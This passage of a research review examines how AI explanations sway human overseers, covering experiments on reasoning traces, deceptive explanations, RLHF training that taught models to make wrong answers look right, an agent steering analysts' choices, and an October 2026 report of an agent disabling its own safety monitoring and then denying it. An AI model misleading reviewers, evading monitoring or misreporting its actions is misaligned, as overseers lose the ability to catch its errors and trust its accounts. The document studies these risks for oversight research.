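Rationales clearly affected agreement only in the bottom row, where they raised it by about 12 percentage points (*p* = 0.006). Overall, experts and non-experts responded to the AI similarly.

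A screener can check an application for a prototype with or without a rationale. But nothing in the application settles whether a proposal is "good enough", so the screener may rely on a fluent rationale instead. Recommendations about whether a proposal was good enough were also the most disputable, since people working without AI disagreed with them about three quarters of the time.

Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with outside judges' ratings of the proposals to see whether following the AI led to better choices. Screeners who saw only recommendations chose better proposals than people without AI or people who also saw rationales. The working paper reports this result only as a supplementary analysis and focuses on how closely people followed the AI. *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes the rationales as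 particularly effective because screeners were more likely to follow them, and so treats agreement as a success whether or not the advice was good.

Later versions emphasized decision quality more. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that screeners did better with either form of AI advice than with no AI, but did no better with rationales than with bare recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a news report on the latest version, quotes its finding that bare recommendations improved decisions and rationales did not. With rationales, screeners rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should have advanced.

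In all three versions, rationales raised compliance but did not lead to better choices than recommendations alone. The versions differ on whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI. All three use the same experiment, so their shared findings are not independent confirmation.

According to Wright, the 2026 version attributes the result to persuasive text replacing people's own checking. The working paper only weakly supports this explanation. Decision times did not differ between the conditions, and the number of mouse clicks differed only slightly, if at all. Among people who saw rationales, those who clicked more were more likely to overrule the AI when it rejected a proposal on factual grounds. Closer reading may have exposed mistakes, but people who already disagreed may also have clicked more to find support for their view.

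### Does more persuasive writing persuade people more?

If fluent writing causes the extra agreement, stronger rhetoric might cause even more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether the person's income was above a certain level or whether the person, a student, had passed a course. They also saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

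Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

Contrary to their expectations, Marusich and colleagues found that more persuasive explanations did not raise reliance or lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (*p* = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw predictions alone, and mildly persuasive explanations had a similar effect that narrowly missed significance. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and had a weaker effect on reliance, perhaps because their exaggerated and manipulative language put people off.

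People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, especially when they saw no explanation. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but it would explain why following a mostly accurate AI more often did not make people noticeably more accurate. If the AI is right 70% of the time and explanations raise agreement by five percentage points for both right and wrong predictions, accuracy rises by only two points, which could easily go undetected with 80 people in each condition.

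The task also gave readers little to check. One student in the data studied for five to ten hours a week, had never failed a class and had missed only two days of school. If an explanation cites these facts as reasons to predict a pass, readers can confirm them in the table, but that does not tell them how often similar students fail.

### Arguments for an answer and arguments against it

The experiment by Palod and colleagues had three groups besides the answer-only and reasoning-trace groups described earlier. Along with the answer, one group saw a summary of the trace, another saw an argument for the answer, and the third saw arguments for and against it. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The researchers deliberately chose problems the participants could not solve, taking them from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had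 finished high school but had no specialist training.

The last two columns show sensitivity, which measures how well readers told right answers from wrong ones, and criterion, which is lower for readers who accepted answers more readily. Both use the formulas from the opening section.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
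| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures give this conclusion little support. Readers with traces told right answers from wrong ones about as well as readers with arguments on both sides, but were more willing to accept answers of either kind. The results for one-sided arguments fit the conclusion better, since these arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones. But acceptance rose by only 3.8 points for wrong answers,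 compared with 13.6 for right ones.

The paper's results for "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, show the same pattern. This share was highest, at 47.3%, among readers who saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. Yet the paper says that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation. A footnote attributes the high figure in the no-explanation group to readers' limited knowledge, but readers in every group had limited knowledge.

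The differences between groups in how often they accepted wrong answers are all uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points. Readers shown arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers 7.3 points less often than readers shown the answer alone, but this could easily be chance. The increases of about 14 points in acceptance of right answers, among readers shown traces or one-sided arguments, are somewhat more reliable.

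Readers who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, so this format may still suit an overseer whose main job is to catch errors. But if the figures held in other settings, traces would lead to more correct judgments overall whenever the AI was right more than about half the time.

It is less clear how arguments against an answer help people who cannot solve the problem. In one example, the AI had correctly evaluated an integral. The argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without showing that the AI had made any of them. A reader who doesn't know calculus cannot tell whether it had. The objections may mainly cancel the persuasive effect of the argument for the answer. That would be consistent with the criterion being almost the same as with no explanation.

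Readers were poor judges of what they had learned from the explanations. In 83.0% of cases, they said a one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written the argument. They said the same of traces in 56.5% of cases. Readers accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer of them correctly (55.8% compared with 66.7%). Feeling that they understood may have made readers less careful, or they may have rated a trace as more helpful because they already believed the answer.

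### The mistakes that readers miss

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in an AI's reasoning, which is different from whether they accept a wrong answer. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture, a description of a social situation, and an AI's verdict on whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound. In the rest, they either removed a necessary step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error and how far they agreed with the verdict.

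| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

A contradiction or an invented detail gives the reader something specific to object to, but nothing on the page marks a missing step. Reasoning traces that leave out a hint that influenced the answer are misleading in the same way. When the researchers examined explanations from six AI models, missing steps were the most common fault, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. Some participants may have failed to flag a missing step because they thought it too obvious to need stating, not because they overlooked it.

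People who missed a planted flaw in the reasoning agreed with the verdict almost as much (4.08) as people who read sound reasoning (4.21). People who noticed a flaw agreed much less (3.30). Outside an experiment, nobody asks readers whether each explanation contains an error, so they may well miss more errors than these participants did.

Using another AI as a checker does not remove the problem. The same six models recognised 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of missing steps. Prompting a model to look specifically for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the model also reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

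Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "clearly" or "perhaps". People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning sounded hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it sounded confident. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system barely changed.

The researchers take this to mean that confident language made people scrutinize the explanations less. However, the three tone figures average about 46%, close to the average for all four rows of the table and well below the 58% average for flawed reasoning alone, so they seem to include the sound explanations. If so, part of the effect may be that people became less willing to report errors, whether or not the errors were real. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording did hide some real flaws.

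### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

Overseers often have information that an AI lacks, such as an impression from an interview. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested in a hiring experiment whether people still use such information after reading the AI's reasoning. The 752 participants predicted whether a company would hire a candidate, based on ratings for education and experience and on ten past decisions. From the 21st candidate on, they also saw a rating for personality fit. The AI never saw this rating, and the researchers told participants so. It counted most of the three ratings in the formula that determined the right answer.

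Participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and some saw a longer version with three lines of argument.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without personality ratings | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with personality ratings | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
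| Gain in accuracy from personality ratings | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Participants relied on the AI less once they knew more than it did, but the drop was smaller when they had read its reasoning. The extra length had no clear effect on how often they agreed with it.

The bottom row exaggerates the harm somewhat. It compares accuracy with and without the personality ratings. Without them, relying on the AI was a good idea, and reasoning modestly improved accuracy. The gain from adding the ratings was therefore smaller partly because accuracy was already higher. The higher agreement in the middle row is more direct evidence that reasoning led people to make less use of what they knew.

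In one of the paper's examples, the AI argues against hiring someone with an education rating of 1 and an experience rating of 3. In its brief reasoning, it cites an earlier candidate with the same experience and much better education, whom the company had rejected. A participant could confirm this from the past decisions. But the AI omits another candidate, whom the company had hired with the same education as the rejected candidate and even less experience. That hire suggested that something besides education and experience mattered.

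Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite the AI's reasoning before participants saw it. For the long version, they told it to give three reasons that supported the final decision. Unedited reasoning often includes doubts and changes of direction, which might have made participants more careful. The rewritten text is closer to the polished summaries in commercial chatbots, so the result may apply better to those than to full reasoning traces.

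### Tidy plans and plain reasoning

The layout of reasoning may affect how well people can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats. People preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into smaller parts, but they checked answers better with a plain series of steps. With the preferred formats, they more often reported errors in correct reasoning. They also trusted these formats highly and showed little willingness to verify them.

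Some of the figures appear in a second-hand, AI-generated article, Pipeline Mag's *The AI Plan You Approve Is the One You Check Least* (2026). It reports that 50 people worked with 27 problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. Readers located errors most accurately when the trace used plain steps, succeeding 95.5% of the time, and they wrongly flagged 7.7% of correct traces in that format. They wrongly flagged 19.2% when the trace gave a plan before carrying it out, and 20.8% when it solved a series of simpler problems first.

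False alarms are cases in which people doubted correct reasoning, which is closer to underreliance than to overreliance. They therefore cannot show that the favourite format left people worst at noticing when the AI was wrong, as Pipeline Mag claims. The preference for that format was also not overwhelming, since 26% of participants chose it first and an even split between six formats would give each about 17%.

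A plan may look easier to follow but give readers more to keep track of. They have to judge whether the plan is sound, whether the model followed it and whether each step is correct. With a plain series of steps, they can compare each line with the one before it.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

The strongest evidence in favour of written explanations comes from experiments by Cohen and colleagues, which SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes second-hand. In one experiment, 80 people answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

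| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI's answer and its own explanation | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| AI's answer and the probability that it was right | 47.0% |

Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 60%. Readers of the AI's explanations scored 72.5%, so being persuaded more often cannot explain their score. They must have rejected wrong answers more readily than right ones.

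The evidence that the explanations helped people catch errors is weaker than the overall scores suggest. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 35.0% for people who saw probabilities. These figures and the overall scores imply that when the AI was right, people who saw explanations were right about 89% of the time, and people who saw probabilities about 55%. So roughly four fifths of the gap in overall scores came from accepting the AI's right answers. Each group had about 20 people, and each person saw four wrong answers from the AI, so the difference in catching errors could be due to chance.

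Bansal and colleagues had found no significant gain from expert explanations on questions from the same test. In the newer experiment, expert explanations did much worse than the model's. Explanations are therefore not always useful for logic questions, and a larger experiment is needed to show whether the advantage of model-written ones is reliable.

Explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. In an experiment with 100 people, those working alone got 24.6% right, while the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. When the AI was wrong, people who read its explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw a probability. The differences in catching errors between the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

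A smaller experiment with 27 people separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. Participants got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heat map. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

SmarterArticles reports that Cohen and colleagues originally described their findings as a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026 they dropped that phrase and concluded that no kind of support works best for every task. The change fits the evidence, because if explanations only persuaded readers, we would not expect the result on the logic questions.

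### When prose gives readers something they can check

An explanation of the answer to a logic question might be that an argument confuses correlation with causation. The reader can check that claim against the passage, and the answer often depends on it. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes a pattern of shapes in words, which the reader must turn back into shapes before checking anything. That may take as much effort as solving the puzzle. This fits the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations help when they reduce the effort of checking.

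To help readers catch errors, the claims in an explanation must be checkable, and they must be true much more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and a reader confirms the main claim in its explanation. If that claim is equally likely to be true whether the answer is right or wrong, the answer still has a 70% chance of being right.

| Claim is true when the answer is right | Claim is true when the answer is wrong | Chance the answer is right if the claim is true | Chance the answer is right if the claim is false |
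|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 75% | 44% |
| 90% | 20% | 91% | 23% |

In the top row, a reader who confirms the claim should become only slightly more confident. Predictions about students and job applicants are probably closer to this case, because the AI can state accurate facts about a person and still predict the wrong outcome if other facts matter. The bottom row is more like a logic question whose answer depends on a single flaw in the argument.

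The reader also needs enough knowledge to check the explanation. A calculus solution that shows every step is little use to someone who cannot tell whether the steps are valid. In such cases, evidence from outside the explanation may help more. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues on general-knowledge questions, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

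Readers may not have time to check an explanation, even when its claims are simple. At MIT Solve, the AI wrote about 200 words on each of the five criteria, while a timer gave screeners two and a half minutes for the whole proposal. At 240 words a minute, reading all five rationales would take more than four minutes, not counting the time needed to check their claims against the application.

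## Can explanations come to mislead by intent or through training?

Most of the misleading explanations described so far were accidental, such as a heat map that highlighted the wrong area or a language model's sensible-sounding reason for a wrong answer. Even ordinary rationales like these often lead people to accept more of an AI's proposals. But an explanation can also mislead because someone intends it to, because training rewarded the model for winning people's approval, or because the system is pursuing an aim of its own.

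The evidence for these three possibilities is uneven. Experiments show that deliberately misleading explanations can change people's beliefs, but they don't show how often anyone uses such explanations. The claim that training can make explanations misleading rests on a plausible argument and an early experiment with small models. The evidence that systems mislead overseers to further their own aims is the weakest, because the incidents that suggest it often have other possible causes.

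### When a person wants the explanation to mislead

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate news headlines on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. About half saw only a label, "true" or "false". The others also saw an explanation for the label, written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it argues for the wrong label. Each participant received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback.

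Wrong labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32. Wrong labels also lowered belief in true headlines, and deceptive explanations lowered it further.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the result does not necessarily mean that deceptive explanations are more persuasive, because it may partly reflect people's initial ratings. For example, someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

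An earlier version of the paper, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), gives larger totals of 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings, which include a second group who judged trivia statements. The 2025 results come from the 11,780 ratings of headlines.

Some deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the label would not follow even if their claims were true. Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less after reading these explanations than after reading valid deceptive ones (*p* = 0.02). Danry and colleagues found no significant difference for true headlines (*p* = 0.13) and conclude that people can be led to doubt a true headline whether or not the argument is valid. A non-significant result is weak support for that conclusion, but the result for false headlines suggests that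 some readers noticed when an explanation did not support the label.

Checking that an explanation is logically valid offers limited protection, because a valid argument can start from a false claim. For example, an explanation might falsely state that an organisation has announced an event, then conclude that a headline reporting the announcement is true. A reader who checks only the logic would miss the false claim.

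Participants who did well on a test of resisting a tempting first answer were not measurably less affected by the deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more after reading a deceptive explanation. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the explanation, which may have made them feel better informed.

The experiment used only 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation, so a few unusually convincing texts could have affected the results. Participants also had only the headline and what they already knew to check the explanations against, while most overseers have more, such as a radiologist's X-ray or a screener's application.

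In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied experts who had to judge a whole model. The experts were willing to trust a biased model after seeing a misleading explanation of it. A company that wants a regulator or hospital to approve its model has an obvious motive to provide such an explanation, and the people approving the model may have no other description of how it works.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a more recent experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people talked with an AI adviser while making everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each choice had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Some participants had a neutral adviser, while others had one of two advisers with a hidden instruction to promote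 an inferior option.

With the hidden instruction, the odds that people preferred the inferior option were roughly five to eight times as high. The shift reached 38 percentage points for financial choices and 20 points for emotional ones. The study compared whole conversations, so it does not separate the effect of the advisers' reasons from that of the recommendation itself.

Participants' opinions of the advisers did little to reveal which ones were misleading. For financial choices, 86.8% and 78.9% called the two misleading advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. If a person was equally likely to have met the neutral adviser or the first misleading one, learning that they found it helpful lowers the chance that it was misleading only from 50% to 47%. Such ratings would barely distinguish good advice from bad if a company trained its models to earn them.

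### Why rewarding approval can reward looking right

Companies use people's ratings in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The company then adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes the correct answers developers want from the human approval they can measure. Establishing correctness may take several experts with unlimited time, but in practice developers collect judgments from people in a hurry, who overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering. The reward model is trained on these judgments, so it picks up the same weaknesses.

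The argument that this can produce misleading explanations has four steps:

1. The reward depends on whether a reviewer approves an answer, or on a prediction of whether one would.
2. Reviewers sometimes approve wrong answers, and the way an answer is written affects how often they do.
3. A model can therefore earn more reward either by getting more answers right or by making its wrong answers look right.
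4. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward, so it will strengthen the second habit wherever that is the easier one to learn.

Nobody has to intend the result, and the model doesn't need any notion of deceiving people.

A formula like the one for accuracy in the opening section makes the incentive visible. With *p* again as the share of answers that are right, and *a* and *w* as the shares of right and wrong answers that reviewers approve,

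approval = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *w*.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and reviewers approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones.

| Change in the model | Answers right | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| More answers are right | 60% | 40% | 64% |
| Wrong answers look better | 50% | 50% | 65% |

Raising accuracy by ten percentage points increases approval slightly less than raising the rate at which wrong answers pass by ten points. The problem can also reinforce itself, because training rewards accuracy less as wrong answers become more convincing. Each extra point of accuracy adds *a* − *w* points of approval, which is 0.4 in the top row but only 0.3 in the bottom row.

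Rewarding models for reviewers' approval mainly makes them more accurate, rather than misleading, if reviewers recognise nearly all errors or if errors are easier to fix than to disguise. The concern also applies less where developers can reward correctness directly, for instance by running a model's code against thorough tests.

A misleading habit learned in training becomes dangerous to overseers only if it also works on people. The model is trained to score well with a reward model, so what it learns might fool only the reward model. Wen and colleagues mention an older system that got high scores for summaries that people could barely read. Anyone who looked at those summaries would have rejected them.

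### An early test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether it does. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Another wrote short programs. The researchers gave each model RLHF-style training, and people judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged the answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

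The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. The first was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. The second was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
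| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have thought the models had become better at their tasks. The last two columns cover only items the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase did not come from the model failing on different items after training.

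The evaluators also made more mistakes overall. On the questions with task-specific ratings, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. Depending on the case, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. They also did not try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

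The changes in the trained models' outputs fit the argument. Before training, the model's case for a wrong answer was often inconsistent, and sometimes the model defended one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, and their incorrect programs passed evaluators' tests more often.

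Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than further training in general.

The time limit probably mattered a great deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), or about 3,800 words, which would take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument and whatever parts of the passage they could find in time. Reviewers with time to read everything might have caught more of the errors, although many people who rate chatbots' answers spend even less than three minutes on them.

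In the programming case, training used no human ratings. The researchers had seen evaluators write two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward matched people's judgments nearly as well as those judgments matched one another (correlation 0.59, compared with 0.63). It is a reasonable substitute, but the result only shows what happens when training imitates one particular weak method of checking.

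Both models were also small, with about seven billion adjustable numbers each, and much less capable than current ones. A more capable model might make fewer errors, but it might also be better at disguising them. The experiment can't show which effect is larger. It does show that ordinary preference data can produce convincing errors without any reward designed to encourage them.

Other researchers had built a detector that reads a model's internal signals, and it could almost perfectly identify flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own programming model, and it did little better than guessing. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading habits that training produces unintentionally. Perhaps the model contained no signal separating its convincing errors from its correct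 answers, because it had never learned to treat them differently.

### Misleading an overseer to serve an aim

A system with its own aim would give a false explanation because the truth might lead an overseer to stop or change it. A model that had only learned to please reviewers, by contrast, would write convincing wrong answers wherever people found errors hard to spot, whether or not anything else depended on those answers.

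ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. That is a serious failure of oversight because asking an agent what it did is one of the easiest checks available. But one false denial does not establish that the agent had a lasting aim to mislead. It may have lost track of its earlier actions, or its training may have rewarded reassuring answers.

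Evidence of an aim would have to come from a pattern across many different tasks. An aim would explain an agent's false accounts better than confusion or a habit of reassurance if the agent gave them mainly when the truth threatened the same outcome, and gave accurate accounts when nothing was at stake. Even then, researchers would need to rule out that the agent was following an instruction too literally.

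### Honest arguments for a side chosen by coin toss

An agent with a preference may not need to say anything false to influence experts. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) reports a trial that measured how far an agent's preferences could steer experts when it argued honestly. According to the paper, people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

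In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, a data analysis to carry out with an AI coding agent. The practitioners estimated how well an advisory programme had worked for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding it or ending it. Along the way they made four decisions that had two defensible options each, as Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes:

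- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield for each dollar of operating cost
- which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms
- whether to assess all the cooperative's members or only the farms enrolled in the programme
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The practitioners did not know this. The agent had instructions to be honest, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option.

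Across the four analytical decisions, the practitioners chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that people who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

The agent's side in the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 points, which was not significant (*p* = 0.069). With only 50 people, this result is compatible with no effect or a large one. But the earlier decisions also shaped the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the four sides chosen by the coin correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

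Suppose, for example, that the programme raises a farm's harvest by 10% and its costs by 20%. Yield per hectare rises by 10%, which makes the programme look worth expanding, but yield per dollar falls by about 8%, which makes it look worth ending. An agent that persuades the analyst to use one of these measures has largely determined the recommendation without arguing for it.

None of this was overreliance as defined earlier, because neither option was wrong. A practitioner who always followed the agent made no error that a reviewer could find. But the organisation believes it has an expert's independent judgment, when in fact chance decided much of the analysis.

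The trial also doesn't show how much the agent's arguments mattered. It randomized which side the agent argued for but not whether it argued, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the agent's reasons from that of a bare suggestion, or from the convenience of letting the agent continue with the option it had proposed. KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions, people neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like going along than being persuaded. The agent had usually stated its side before people took one.

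When the practitioners later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This doesn't prove that the agent persuaded them either, since people who had simply gone along with it would naturally reuse the reasons on the screen. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that either explanation is possible.

Like reasoning traces that leave out a planted hint, these justifications gave real arguments for the chosen option but omitted something that had strongly influenced the choice. The omission need not have been dishonest, since nobody had asked the practitioners to list their influences. Still, a manager who read only the written justification would have little chance of noticing that the agent had influenced the choice. More than half of the practitioners rated the recommendation as more their own than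 the agent's.

The result may not carry over fully to ordinary work. According to KIberblick, the practitioners knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject of farming, and almost a third had two years of experience or less. The study used only one task, with artificial data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started. They also told the agent to favour a side, which commercial agents are not normally instructed to do.

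But agents can have consistent preferences without such an instruction. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A habit picked up in training would look the same, so this consistency is not evidence of an aim. It could still matter if many analysts use the same agent, because their reports might agree for a reason that isn't stated in any of them.

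## Which changes to explanations and review procedures help?

Making reviewers more suspicious of an AI is fairly easy, but suspicion alone can do harm. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where the advice was right 75% of the time, people who overruled it were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. A good remedy makes people accept fewer wrong outputs without making them reject more right ones, and it takes no more time than the job allows. Few tested remedies clearly do this, though links to reliable sources come closest.

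### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are interruptions that push people to think a problem through instead of relying on a quick impression. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and listed the ingredients it had recognised. When the AI was wrong, its list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so a careful participant could have noticed the mistake.

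In one version, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
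| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost because of wrong AI suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that accuracy fell slightly when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. The gain from catching more errors therefore seems to have been partly offset by people rejecting more good advice.

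The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the slowest. A reviewer with 120 cases a day would spend an hour waiting if each case had a 30-second delay.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people disliked the versions that helped most, but the evidence for this is mixed. People rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but chance could explain the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system often. However, people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

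### Addressing the answer a person would have given

Most explanations give reasons only for the AI's answer. A contrastive explanation compares that answer with the one the reader might have given instead. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) trained a model on people's unaided choices to predict the likely human answer. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. If the AI recommended running for someone who wanted to lose weight, and most people would have picked pilates, the explanation could be that running is better cardiovascular exercise.

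People learned from these explanations. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, they got 47% of the answers right, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for people who had never had AI help. But while using the AI, they accepted 58% of its wrong suggestions, the same share as people who saw ordinary explanations.

The experiment's design may be partly to blame. When the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was even worse, so the comparison made the AI's answer look good. The AI's wrong answers were also the ones people were most likely to give on their own.

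Another group chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They accepted 59% of the wrong suggestions, so choosing first did not protect them from the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that criticism of a person's own answer is especially persuasive. Contrastive explanations like these may still make people better reviewers in the long run, if they retain what they learn.

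### Disclaimers, highlighted doubts and missing answers

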